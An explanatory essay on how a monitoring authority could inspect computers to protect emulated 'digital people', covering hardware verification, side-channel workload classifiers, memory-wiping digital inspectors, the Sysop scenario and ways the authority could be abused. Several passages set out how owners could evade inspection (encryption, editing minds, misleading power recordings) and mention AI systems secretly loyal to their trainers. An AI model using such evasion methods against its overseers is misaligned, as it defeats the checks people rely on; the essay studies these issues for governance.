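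Some of the technology needed for inspections already exists. Nvidia's H100 chip has a built-in key, secure boot and a protected mode called Confidential Computing, which hides a program and its data even from the machine's owner. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of technology to test AI models without exposing them. But Ansari reports that the protected mode does not yet cover work spread over several chips, and one digital person might need 20,000. Baker and colleagues expect that determined attackers could break the current versions. Intel reported 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

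Certificates would need some redesign for digital people. An AI model usually stays the same while people use it, so inspectors can test it once and then check that the owner is still running that version. A digital person changes with every new memory, so the file inspectors approved on Monday would not match the one running on Tuesday. Inspectors would do better to certify the emulator and the virtual environment's software, which need not change, and to require that both limit what an owner can do to the person inside.

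The authority could instead attach its own devices, so that it doesn't have to rely on chips that a rival country may have designed. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds. Network taps record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors measure things like power use, from which inspectors can estimate how much work the chips did. If a chip does a trillion operations for each joule of energy and uses a million joules, it has done about 10^18 operations. The inspectors then check whether the estimated total matches the total work the owner has declared.

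The estimate would be rough, because the energy a chip needs for each operation depends on the program. That may be acceptable for monitoring AI, where a small undeclared project is less worrying than a huge one, but it is less acceptable for protecting digital people. At a site with a million H100s, a 2% error could hide 20,000 chips, which is enough to run one person at normal speed.

Power use can also give clues about what kind of program a computer is running. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, although nobody had systematically tested them against owners trying to fool them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses recordings designed for that test. It has 930 genuine and 680 deliberately misleading five-second recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip, covering 17 AI models and 25 non-AI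 programs. Nobody can collect such recordings from a human emulation until one exists.

A brain simulation would also count as a non-AI program, and AI inspectors mostly want to set those aside. Baker and colleagues suggest that the owner could move such programs to ordinary processors, or that inspectors could read the code and classify them as something other than AI. Either step would satisfy an inspector looking for dangerous AI, but an inspector looking for captive digital people would still have to examine the programs further.

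Re-running part of a computation is the most troubling inspection method to apply to digital people. To check an owner's account of how an AI model was trained, inspectors repeat random segments of the training on their own chips and see whether the results match. If the computation was an hour of somebody's torture, repeating it would put a person through that hour again. Inspectors would have to avoid re-running, or use it only on parts of the computation that contain no experience, such as simulated weather. Some plans also have chips save a snapshot of the model at regular intervals. A snapshot of a digital person is a copy of that person, so the authority's archive would hold the files that thieves would most like to steal.

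Developers have so far spent little on any of this. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of designs, and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for similar work. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters that count a chip's operations, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If governments waited for the first human emulation before starting, it could take another five and a half to eight years for the meters to be in widespread use.

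### Visiting the site

Inspectors have visited nuclear plants for decades, and most of what they do there would work at a data centre. They could check seals and cameras for tampering, compare the chips with the registry, and check for hidden rooms while the building is under construction. Visits take a lot of staff, though, and inspectors learn little about what happens between visits.

Owners would worry about what information the inspectors took away. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectors supply and guard the computers that analyse the evidence, while the inspected side controls the room that houses those computers. The inspectors then know that nobody has altered their equipment, and the inspected side can check how much information leaves the room, which might be a single "pass" or "fail".

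People who work at the site could also help inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office the inspectors control, and that every visit last equally long so that nobody can tell who reported something. Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. A private owner with a stolen file, however, might have no employees. The best witness would be the digital person. Inspectors could run the digital people an owner had declared on the authority's own computer and interview them there. But the owner could have erased the relevant memories, so it would prove little if they seemed calm.

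### Acting on a violation

When evidence is unclear, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors start with questions, then move on to closer inspection, temporary pauses and partial penalties. If a government is clearly cheating, other countries could impose sanctions or stop keeping their side of the agreement.

Some designs would let the authority restrict the chip itself, which would need a new digital licence periodically and would slow to perhaps 1% of its normal performance without one. One design spreads 10,000 small locks across each chip, so that disabling a few achieves nothing. Each lock uses fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. Nobody has built a working version that could resist a government.

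Another proposal, FlexHEG, puts the chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that enforces the rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the owner or a quorum of countries could set those rules, with no central authority. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. If so, governments could share control of the world's computers by treaty without merging into a world government, though they would still have to agree on the rules.

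Switching off chips is a good way to stop a dangerous AI project, but it is a poor way to help a digital person held captive on them. Slowing the chips to 1% of their normal speed would only make the person live through their captivity more slowly. Cutting the power would erase everything since the person's last save, and could kill them if there was no save. To rescue them, the authority would have to pause every chip they were running on at once, copy them to a safe computer and restart them there. Copying a person whose file takes up 3.5 petabytes would take a little over three days at 100 gigabits a second. The person would experience none of that time, but the authority would then hold their file and have to decide who got it.

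### The digital inspector

With every method so far, letting inspectors see more reduces what they can miss but increases what they can leak. Bostrom and Shulman suggest avoiding this trade-off by sending in a mind that can forget what it has seen.

The proposed inspector would be a digital mind with full access to a private computer. It would look at everything, report only whether a crime was taking place, and then discard its memory of the visit. Its source code could be open, so that owners, governments and campaigners could all check how it worked. The computer's owner could also watch the inspector's file return to its state before the visit, whereas a human inspector could not honestly promise to forget what they had seen.

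The short report protects privacy very well against bulk copying, because one yes-or-no answer a day is 365 bits a year, while a digital person's file might contain 28 million billion bits. But a single bit can do serious damage if the inspector secretly checks something else, such as whether the owner supports the opposition. That report would be the same length, so limiting the length protects privacy only to the extent that people understand what the inspector does.

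Open code may not reveal an emulated inspector's motives, because anyone can read the program that runs the emulation, but the motives would lie in trillions of connections that no one knows how to interpret. Bostrom and Shulman see the same difficulty in "treaty bots", artificial minds that rival countries might build together to enforce an agreement. Building the bot together doesn't make it trustworthy if one side is better at hiding flaws than the other is at finding them. They suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build one that is good enough.

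The design also assumes that the inspector sees what is really there. But whoever controls a computer controls what reaches the senses of any digital person running on it, including an inspector. An inspector running on the owner's computer would therefore need the kind of protected hardware that Baker and colleagues doubt is secure today. Otherwise, it would need to run on a separate computer with a trustworthy connection to the owner's machine.

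A court would also want more evidence than the inspector's "yes". Somebody would have to collect that evidence after an alarm, and the owner's privacy would then depend on ordinary rules about searches. If the inspector raised a false alarm once in a thousand visits, daily visits to a million innocent owners would lead to a thousand of these searches every day.

If the inspector is conscious, its own welfare matters too. It would have to look for torture and then lose its memory of any it found. Most inspections would presumably be dull, and some people might be glad to forget the disturbing ones, but the authority would be creating a large workforce of minds with very short working lives.

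The closest proposal for current use is an AI auditor. Baker and colleagues note that an AI system could design new tests during an audit, as a human auditor does, and that its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. They think it is unclear when such systems will be capable and reliable enough.

### Joint teams from rival powers

Shulman starts with a harder case, in which two governments distrust each other too much to accept the same inspector. He imagines that each government is run by copies from its own superorganism and contributes copies of a trusted member to joint teams that watch both countries for treaty violations.

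An open-source program surrounds each team and protects its members from tampering. All members receive the same outside information, and each has a separate way to alert the world, so none can suppress another's warning. Their messages must be short, which leaves little room for hidden codes, and public, so that both governments read the same words. The program regularly returns every member to a saved state. A country can then let a rival's inspectors into its most secret buildings without worrying that they will go home with plans for an attack.

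This design is attractive because each government has to trust only its own copy and the program around it, not the whole team. To hide a violation, a government would have to deceive or corrupt every team member from the other side.

Separate alarms make a cover-up harder but a false accusation easier. Shulman allows countries to use what the monitors learn to punish a treaty violation, so a government that wanted a pretext for war could send copies willing to lie. Other members could contradict them, but the public would see only a few short, conflicting messages. The treaty would need a way to settle these disputes, such as sending a new team from countries with no stake in the result.

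Regular resets also make gradual changes harder to notice. A team that forgets each day's work might see a digital person who seems slightly more frightened than the average resident, but never learn that the same person was cheerful a month ago. The team could leave notes for its successors, but detailed notes would bring back the risk of leaks.

Shulman's teams could not exist until emulations did, and his example assumes that emulations already run the governments. The teams would also need stable loyalties, and the governments would need to be sure that each saved copy was the person it was supposed to be. The teams are therefore a poor way to protect the first digital people, though they could help protect later ones. Shulman thinks that extending the system to more and more superorganisms could eventually produce a singleton, in which case the world authority would grow out of the inspections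 instead of coming first.

### What would stay out of reach

Even perfect inspectors could examine only the computers they knew about. Companies have already sold millions of advanced chips without the features these plans require. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Governments could trace many of them through sales records and attach devices to those they found. The rest would eventually wear out or become outdated, but even a slow computer could hold a digital person if it had enough memory.

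The authority could also miss undeclared sites. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect, but Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret buildings. National spy agencies would do much of the searching. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, has often learned of violations from such agencies, and a new world authority might similarly depend on its most powerful members for intelligence.

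Encryption could also hide what a known computer is doing. Most encryption protects data only in storage or on the way between machines, and the chip has to decode the data before working on it. A law could require owners to give inspectors access to the decoded data. But fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decoding it, so an inspector with full access to the machine, but not the key, would see only meaningless numbers.

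This kind of encryption currently takes far too much computing power to be used for running a digital person. It typically makes a program thousands of times slower, and sometimes a million times slower, though engineers are designing special chips to reduce the slowdown. On a computer that could otherwise run a digital person at normal speed, a ten-thousandfold slowdown would leave them with about 53 minutes of experience a year. The encrypted file would also take up much more memory. For now, these limits protect potential victims better than any inspector could. If encrypted computing became efficient enough, the authority might have to ban it on large machines, which would also take it away from hospitals and banks that use it to protect their patients and customers.

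Distance would cause problems that better engineering could not solve. A signal takes up to about 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an inspector on Earth could wait 44 minutes for an answer. A prisoner running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through a month in that time. A call for help from the nearest star beyond the Sun would take more than four years to reach Earth, and rescuers would take even longer to arrive. Inspectors would have to travel with the computers and have the power to act alone. Shulman thinks that once people have spread through space, it may be too late to create a singleton.

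### The Sysop

In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a world in which a trusted superintelligent AI would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system, so nobody would need to inspect computers. He called this the Sysop scenario, after "system operator", an old name for the person in charge of a shared computer.

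The Sysop would prevent abuse by controlling physical objects much as an operating system controls memory. On an ordinary computer, the operating system stops a program from changing another program's memory without permission. Under the Sysop, someone could build a computer out of anything they liked, but it would not work if they tried to run a person on it without that person's consent. The victim would never exist, so nobody would have to find or rescue them.

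This would remove most of the limits on inspection. The Sysop would already control the matter in old chips and secret buildings, and encryption would not help anyone if the Sysop had been present when they chose the key. The only remaining limit would be distance, which the Sysop could deal with by spreading along with the people.

The Sysop proposal depends on very large assumptions. Somebody has to build a superintelligence, give it fine control over matter, and get its rules right before it takes over. Those rules would have to settle questions that people still argue about, such as whether someone can consent to a year of dull work on behalf of a copy. A mistake in them would apply everywhere, whereas a monitoring authority that made the same mistake would leave at least some computers beyond its reach, where people could live differently. People could correct the Sysop's mistake only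 if its rules allowed them to.

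## Whether an inspector could recognise a person in a running program

Even if inspectors could get into a computer, read everything in it and trust what they saw, they would still have to decide whether it contained a person, whether that person was suffering, and whether the person had agreed to it. The easiest person to recognise would be an unaltered copy of someone whose scan the authority already has. Edited copies would be harder, and minds that were not copied from a brain harder still. A person who exists only in another mind's imagination might be the hardest to recognise.

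### An unaltered copy

If the law made laboratories register every brain scan, an inspector could look for a program whose pattern of connections matched one of the scans. A digital person's connections change as they learn, but after a month of running, a copy would presumably still share most of its connections with the scan. If an owner shuffled the order in which the file lists the neurons, a simple comparison of files would fail, but a comparison of which neurons connect to which would probably still work.

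Suffering should also be easiest to recognise in a copied brain, because its simulated neurons should behave in pain as the original's did. But pain and suffering don't always occur together. A marathon runner, for example, is in pain but wouldn't want the police to stop the race. Even when an inspector finds suffering, there may be no crime, because the digital person may be grieving for a friend.

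Consent might leave no trace in a person's mind. Someone could choose to live through a simulated shipwreck and ask to forget, until it ended, that it was a simulation. An inspector who interrupted would find a terrified person begging for help. Only a record from before the simulation began would show that they had agreed, and an owner could forge one.

### An altered copy

An owner who expected an inspection could edit a digital person so that they no longer looked like a victim, for instance by cutting the link between feeling pain and showing it. The inspector could compare the edited mind with the registered scan and see which connections differed, but might not know what the changes did.

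Bostrom and Shulman suggest a safeguard in which an earlier saved state of a digital mind could watch the effects of a later change and then approve or veto it. An inspector could wake the version saved before the change, show them what they had become, and ask whether they wanted this. If the authority kept the saved state, an owner who had edited the person's goals could not have edited that answer too.

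It is less clear which earlier version should have the veto. A devout twenty-year-old might be horrified by the atheist they became at forty, even if nobody had tampered with them. Waking the earlier version also creates another person the authority would have to look after, and that person has just learned that someone may be torturing their copy.

### A mind of another design

If a mind was not copied from a brain, the inspector has no original to compare it with and would need a theory of which systems are conscious. These theories range from panpsychism, which holds that even electrons have some experience, to illusionism, which holds that human consciousness is itself a kind of illusion. Bostrom and Shulman note that many theories, read literally, imply that extremely simple programs could be conscious to some degree.

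An inspector could not settle whether a running program is a person by judging its behaviour. Bostrom and Shulman describe a learning program that controls a virtual animal, with virtual pain sensors that lower its reward. It would learn to avoid whatever set off the sensors, to cradle an injured limb, and to seek out virtual drugs that dulled the sensors. Biologists treat behaviour like this as evidence of pain in animals, and existing algorithms could produce it. Bostrom and Shulman see this as some reason to think such programs might matter morally, while allowing that they may lack something important inside. They add that a program working on spreadsheets could share many of the relevant properties of a sentient animal without having a limb to cradle. An inspector who went by behaviour would therefore flag many simple virtual animals and might miss the spreadsheet program.

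An inspector might also look for the wrong things. Davis (2022), in *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, objects that Bostrom and Shulman mostly treat artificial minds as bigger or smaller humans. People developed ideas like consent, rights and exploitation for creatures that evolved a drive to survive and reproduce and therefore resent serving a master, but a designed mind might want something else entirely.

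Davis's example is a political campaign that trains AI systems to argue with voters online. The candidate loses, but the systems go on posting. Losing a social media account annoys a human, whereas losing air causes panic, because evolution selected for a fear of suffocation. A long training process that rewarded persuasive posts produced these systems, so Davis suggests that silencing them might feel to them more like suffocation than censorship. An inspector using a checklist of human harms would record that they had lost some freedom of speech, but the checklist would not include the harm they might actually be suffering.

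One of the two authors replied that the propositions were what remained of an abandoned book, and that they had decided to publish them as a working outline. He guessed that reasoning by analogy works poorly in this area but that reasoning from first principles might be just as error-prone or worse, and he was somewhat tolerant of both. The propositions also begin with a warning that human norms will not always fit digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom had already argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that many moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that such minds may not share.

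I think Davis is mostly right about artificial minds, but the objection is weak for unaltered emulations, which would have all the drives that evolution gave the scanned person. The objection gets stronger the more an owner edits them.

### A person inside another mind

Mind crime is Bostrom's term for harm done to conscious beings that exist only inside a computation, including inside another mind. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, lists four ways in which an advanced AI might commit it:

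- To predict what people will do, the AI models them in so much detail that the models are people.
- It imagines alien civilisations in enough detail to include conscious aliens.
- The most efficient design for one of its parts, perhaps one that does something as dull as allocating memory, happens to be conscious.
- While considering how to improve itself, it runs and deletes conscious versions of itself.

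Yudkowsky, in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), explains the first of these with an example from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as their model of the solar system predicted, astronomers deduced that Neptune existed. Their model tracked a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, so it was a simulation. An AI trying to predict people that accurately might simulate them too, and a model good enough to explain why someone talks about their experiences might have experiences of its own. The AI might try out trillions of such models and delete each one when its predictions failed.

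An AI might avoid this by working with probabilities and leaving many details blank, just as a forecaster can predict an election without imagining every voter. Arbital says that efficient models may well work this way, but that a model with some details left blank could still contain enough of a mind to be conscious.

Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital method actor who plays a suffering character by creating one inside their own mind. The character really does suffer, while the actor feels fine. Bostrom and Shulman say that protective rules may therefore have to cover what happens entirely within an AI's private thoughts.

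This would be an extraordinary power to give an inspector, and for ordinary emulations it seems unnecessary. An unaltered emulation of a novelist would imagine characters no more vividly than the novelist did, and we don't inspect human novelists to protect their characters. The worry is about minds much larger than human minds or very different from them. An inspector might have to find a person who has no file or program of their own inside a mind that nobody understands.

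### Why no test can settle every program

Nobody can write a detector that examines any program and always correctly determines whether it would ever run a person. The reasons go back to a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Roughly, for any interesting fact about what programs compute, no single procedure can check every program for it and always be right. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with programs that add one to a number. Infinitely many programs do this, some in very roundabout ways, and no procedure can identify them all without ever making a mistake.

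Suppose a program searches the even numbers above two for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and starts an emulation of a person if it finds one. Mathematicians have tried for more than 250 years to find out whether such a number exists. A detector that could determine whether the program will ever run a person would answer their question. By substituting other searches, the detector's owner could find out whether any search would ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do that.

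The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, says it follows trivially from Rice's theorem that people can't be perfectly separated from nonpeople. The theorem may not apply so directly, because it is about a program's results, and whether a program contains a person may depend on how it gets them. The example of the search holds whether or not the theorem applies.

None of this should worry inspectors very much. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the theorem rules out a procedure that decides every case, but it may still be possible to decide a particular one. Inspectors also have an easier question, because they mainly need to know whether a person is running now. While the program in the example is still checking numbers, it is not running a person, and inspectors can check again later.

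The authority could also avoid having to assess every possible program by requiring the owners of large computers to write their software in a form that inspectors know how to check, and refusing permission for the rest. Many programming languages already do something similar. Their automatic checks reject any program they can't confirm is free of certain errors, including some that would have worked. Owners would lose some harmless programs, and the number would depend on how good the checks were.

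### Tests that only clear programs

Yudkowsky's proposal, the nonperson predicate, takes a similar approach. It is a test that returns either "Definitely not a person" or "Don't know", in Arbital's wording. It may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never return "Definitely not a person" for a program that contains a person.

A test that always returned "Don't know" would meet this standard but be useless, so the difficulty is clearing enough programs to make testing worthwhile. Inspectors can combine several tests, because a program is safe as soon as any one of them clears it. A quick test could clear most software, and inspectors could save the slower ones for programs that model people. Yudkowsky thought that half a solution to the mystery of consciousness would be enough in theory, because the tests only have to identify processes that are definitely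 not conscious. But he suspected that nobody could clear up half of the confusion and leave the rest. He admitted that he had only trivial tests of this kind.

Inspectors looking only for human emulations could first check how much memory a program uses. One gigabyte is too little to store the connections of a human brain, so they could clear a program that uses only that much without any theory of consciousness. But this check would not rule out some other kind of person, and Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that a human mind is the simplest that can be sentient.

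Clearing whole categories of software is riskier than it looks. Arbital points out that even a program that calculates how planets move under gravity could run a person, because an enormous system of moving bodies could act as a computer. Inspectors would therefore have to check the bodies' starting positions as well as the type of program. This would be an extremely slow way for an owner to run a captive, so it is a bigger concern with a powerful AI searching for any method its rules don't forbid.

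That concern also makes it hard to hand the whole problem to an AI. Yudkowsky argues that if the AI's definition of a person has a gap, the most accurate model of a human that the definition permits is unusually likely to fall into it. Asking the AI for a better definition might not help, because it might simulate a great many people to predict what they would say. A commenter on the Arbital entry finds this implausible, arguing that an AI with only a rough grasp of human views would know that people object to being simulated, and could avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. They disagree largely about how much an AI has to understand about people before it can tell which cases are doubtful, and neither had a working system as evidence.

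### Access, Monitor, Prevent

The philosophers Saad and Bradley propose not creating digital minds that we can't read. Under their proposal, "Access, Monitor, Prevent", developers may create an advanced digital mind only if they have access to its experiences, meaning they can tell roughly what it feels from what its parts are doing. They then monitor it and prevent it from entering any state that goes with suffering in humans.

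The access comes from a thought experiment about "dancing qualia", where qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. It starts with the same operation as the argument in Karnofsky's FAQ, in which surgeons replace a brain's neurons with devices that do the same job:

1. The patient is looking at a red apple. Suppose that the finished silicon brain would see it as green.
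2. Divide the operation into stages, each replacing no more than a tenth of the brain. Somewhere along the way, two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in the colour they see.
3. Switch the patient back and forth between those two stages. The apple turns from red to green and back again in front of them.
4. Every stage does the same job, so the patient's behaviour never changes. Asked whether anything odd is happening, they say that they are just looking at a red apple.

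Saad and Bradley find it very hard to believe that a normal, rational person could miss a large change in their own experience. They conclude that the silicon brain, if it is conscious, has experiences much like the human's. The argument doesn't rule out slight differences, because nobody would expect a patient to notice those. That matters little here, since a mind whose experience closely resembles a comfortable human's is not in agony.

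A digital mind passes their test if a gradual series of replacements could turn it into a normally functioning human while preserving the details of how it works. The replacements must be physically possible, though nobody has to carry them out. Matching human behaviour is not enough to pass. A duplicate brain made of antimatter might work in exactly the same way as an ordinary one, but surgeons could never swap it in piece by piece, because antimatter and ordinary matter destroy each other on contact. We therefore can't use the argument to work out what the duplicate would feel.

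Emulations are the most likely to pass. Systems built by machine learning would almost certainly fail, since nothing in their training makes them work like a brain. Saad and Bradley admit this is a serious limitation. A rule that forbids most ways of building advanced AI gives up many benefits, and developers are less likely to adopt it. Saad and Bradley hope such a rule would do some good even if only some places applied it.

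They also admit that checking whether a mind passes would be very difficult technically. Building the intermediate stages would create minds that the rule has not yet approved, so somebody would have to show by theory that the mind passes. Even a well-meant change could break the rule. If a developer deleted the part of an emulation that produces pain, the emulation would no longer work like a normal human, and inspectors could no longer tell what it was experiencing.

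Saad and Bradley consider relaxing the rule in small steps. Developers could give an approved mind 1% more memory, approve the new version, and repeat. After 70 rounds its memory would have doubled. But each round makes the mind a little less like any human's, so they expect confidence about its experiences to fall.

The proposal is written for developers who want to avoid causing suffering. A sadist with a stolen file already has a mind that passes the test, and wants to put it in the states the rule forbids. Still, the research behind the proposal would be useful to an inspector. If scientists learned which patterns of brain activity accompany suffering in humans, inspectors could look for those patterns in any emulation that nobody had altered much.

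### A hundred thousand innocent owners

Even a very good test would cause trouble if the authority used it on enough computers. Suppose that there are 100 million capable computers and that 100 of the owners are abusers. A test catches all 100, and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else:

0.001 × 99,999,900 ≈ 100,000 innocent owners.

The test is right about 99.9% of innocent owners, but abusers are so rare that it would still flag about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. If a thorough search took a team one day, 400 teams working 250 days a year would need a year to search everyone it flagged.

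A second test would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first test's. Suppose it is just as accurate, and the authority searches only the owners whom both tests flag.

| Tests an owner must fail | Abusers flagged | Innocent owners flagged | Innocent owners per abuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Two, with unrelated mistakes | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Two, where half of the first test's false alarms also fool the second | 100 | About 50,000 | About 500 |

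The last row is probably closer to what would happen if both tests examined the same program for signs of a person. A hospital's detailed simulation of a brain, or a game with unusually lifelike characters, might cause a false alarm in both tests for the same reason. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as the owner's purchase records or employees' reports.

Requiring two tests also lets more abusers escape if the tests are imperfect. If each test independently caught 90% of abusers, both would flag 81 of the 100. The authority could instead search everyone flagged by either test, which would catch 99 abusers, but it would then also search about 200,000 innocent owners.

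The number of computers to be tested matters as much as the quality of the test. If a digital person needs 20,000 H100s, the chips forecast for the end of 2026 could form at most 2,000 clusters large enough to run one. The same test would wrongly flag about two of these clusters, which inspectors could visit in a week.

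## How a monitoring authority could be abused, and what could restrain it

A police officer who searches a house can read a diary but not its author's mind. Digital people lack this protection because their memories, beliefs and fears are all data on a computer. Anyone who can read all of that data can also save it and run a copy of the person. An officer who wanted to know whom a digital dissident met last week could start a copy of the dissident in a simulated café, have a simulated friend ask the question, and delete the copy afterwards. If the first conversation failed, the officer could try a thousand others without the original ever finding out.

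An inspector who could also change the data could rewrite a digital dissident's beliefs. A world authority might not need that power, but it could hardly rescue digital people without the power to pause and copy them. An authority able to read and stop every capable computer would therefore have much the same power over all digital people that it was supposed to take away from their owners. Biological people would be safer, but the authority could still read their files and switch off the computers their banks and hospitals rely on.

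### How inspection could wrong the people it protects

Even an honest inspection might wrong the person inspected. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and then tests to see whether she is safe to sell. Surveillance is one of ten ways they list in which the company plausibly wrongs her. The company monitors everything Emma does and thinks, usually without telling her, because it wants to know how she behaves when she believes nobody is watching. She therefore has no chance to consent. The company might eventually reshape her into someone who would agree to the monitoring, but Bradley and Saad object to consent that rests on deception and brainwashing. They compare Emma to a citizen of a future totalitarian state that constantly tracks people's thoughts and actions.

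The company is checking whether its own product is dangerous, whereas a monitoring authority would be looking for people who need help. That is a better reason to look inside someone's mind, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Inspectors would also learn more from unannounced visits. The authority could at least tell everyone that inspections happen, just as drivers know that there are speed cameras. But people who know that an inspector may read their thoughts might try not to have certain thoughts, which would itself be a harm.

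A defender of inspection could reply that digital people gain far more from the authority than they lose. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence of Emma's makers, who might give her enough pleasure to outweigh what she goes through. They answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having once supported a colleague's pay rise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. This objection is weaker against an honest authority, because inspection is how it would find people to rescue, while a punch does nothing to bring about a pay rise. Inspection is closer to a medical examination, which most people find acceptable if the patient has consented and the doctor keeps the results private.

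Many digital people would probably agree to inspections. Someone living on a stranger's server has a lot to gain from them, while someone who lives alone on their own hardware has little to gain and gives up just as much privacy. Letting people refuse would be fairer, but a captive's owner would then refuse on the captive's behalf, or edit the captive to refuse. The authority would therefore have to inspect some people against their will to protect the others.

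Emma's makers also show how the power to edit minds could be abused. When she starts to believe that humans should not dominate AI systems, they delete the belief. They make her feel fear or anxiety whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it, and they make her averse to reflecting on her own values. An authority with this power could do the same to citizens who thought it was too powerful, and so suppress dissent without arresting anyone.

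### Seizure by the people who run it

Shulman imagines a police force made up of copies of one trusted official, which shows how the staff could take control. Recruiters would first test copies of a candidate exhaustively, using staged situations and direct observation of the software that runs their minds. They could then make billions of copies, enough to staff the army and the civil service too, and keep replacing them with fresh ones so their loyalties didn't change. Each of the other residents might have a copy watching them.

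The watchers' behavior would depend on whom the recruiters had copied. Copies of someone devoted to a liberal constitution might stop people from torturing anyone or building weapons of mass destruction, and ignore everything else they saw. They might also refuse illegal orders from the head of the authority, which copies of someone devoted to the head would obey. The public might not be able to tell which kind of watchers it had until someone gave an illegal order.

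A director who wanted to seize power could take four steps:

1. Choose the person to copy, and change the tests so that they measure loyalty to the director.
2. Replace the human inspectors with copies, and tell the public that this will save money.
3. Have the copies find out which judges, generals and ministers would resist.
4. Pause every digital opponent on the same day, and shut down the computers that the biological ones depend on.

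This plan avoids a problem that has stopped many coups. People who seize power by force usually need thousands of helpers, some of whom may refuse. In October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, the armed police and soldiers nearby did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. A recruiter who could test copies of each candidate in a simulation of that march would reject anyone who did not shoot.

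In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a billionaire who is a bad leader will struggle to build an effective organisation today. An emulation could spend the money on more copies of itself, which would share the same goal and need little management, so a thousand times the resources could bring a thousand times the capacity. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought warned of a similar danger from AI systems that replace soldiers and officials, whether those systems are openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to whoever trained them.

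Copying also changes the odds of betrayal. Suppose 1% of the people who pass the loyalty tests are secretly disloyal. If the authority hires a million different people, about 10,000 will be disloyal, but the other 990,000 can stop them. If it instead hires a million copies of one person, there is a 99% chance that all of them are loyal and a 1% chance that none are.

Giving every digital resident their own watcher would, at first, roughly double the computing needed to run the population, because each watcher would need about as much as any other digital person. The director would need far fewer watchers to take over, though, and a few thousand copies in the control room might be enough.

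### Gradual widening of its purposes

An authority could also become oppressive without anyone planning it. A system that could search the world's computers for torture victims would be expensive to build, but adding a second search would cost very little. Parliaments might first ask inspectors to look for stolen copies of people, which is close to the original purpose. They might then add designs for biological weapons, because a single one could kill millions, and later fraud, tax evasion and pirated films. By the time a government asked for a list of people planning an illegal protest, inspectors would have been reporting ordinary crimes for years.

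Each addition would help somebody, so opponents would have to argue each time against protecting a particular group of victims. The harm would come from all the additions together, but parliaments would vote on them only one at a time.

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, grew in a similar way. Its official task in 1950 was to fight agents and saboteurs. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) recounts how it expanded after a national uprising in 1953 until it was spying on the entire population. Local zeal also affected how many people it watched. A third of the citizens under constant surveillance lived in Karl-Marx-Stadt, a district with only 11% of the population.

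Democracies have widened surveillance too. A 2001 US law let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. A secret court later accepted that the law covered the records of nearly every phone call in the country. The public learned of the collection in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about it. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it.

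### Theft and sabotage

Someone could do enormous harm with the authority's access without taking over the authority itself. A dishonest inspector could copy a scientist's file during a routine visit, sell it to a company abroad and record the visit as normal. An outsider could steal an inspector's credentials and do the same from another country.

The authority's own archive of registered brain scans and saved earlier versions of people would be an even better target for thieves. In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen sensitive background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. A thief who stole files from the authority's archive could run copies of the people themselves.

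Suppose thieves steal 1,000 digital people a year from private computers. An authority stops all of these thefts, but once a century somebody steals its archive, which holds scans of ten million people. That averages 100,000 stolen people a year, a hundred times as many as before. The authority could reduce this danger by leaving each scan with the person it came from, or with a guardian they chose, and asking for it only during an investigation. Investigations would then take longer, and some guardians would lose the scans.

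A saboteur would be more interested in the power to switch computers off. If every capable computer obeyed a shutdown command from the authority, a forged command could stop all of them at once. That could kill any digital people who had no saved copy. The saboteur could also threaten a shutdown and demand a ransom.

### Lawful use by a bad government

The authority could become dangerous without anyone breaking a rule. An extremist party or a group of authoritarian governments could win a majority on its council and change the definition of an offence. For example, it could make it a crime to run an "unstable" mind and define instability to include hostility to the government. Inspectors would report the digital people who fitted the definition, judges would confirm that the reports were accurate, and owners would have to switch those people off.

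The staff might find this kind of abuse the hardest to resist. An honest inspector who would refuse to help with a coup might still believe in enforcing laws they disliked, and the authority would have chosen its inspectors partly for that belief.

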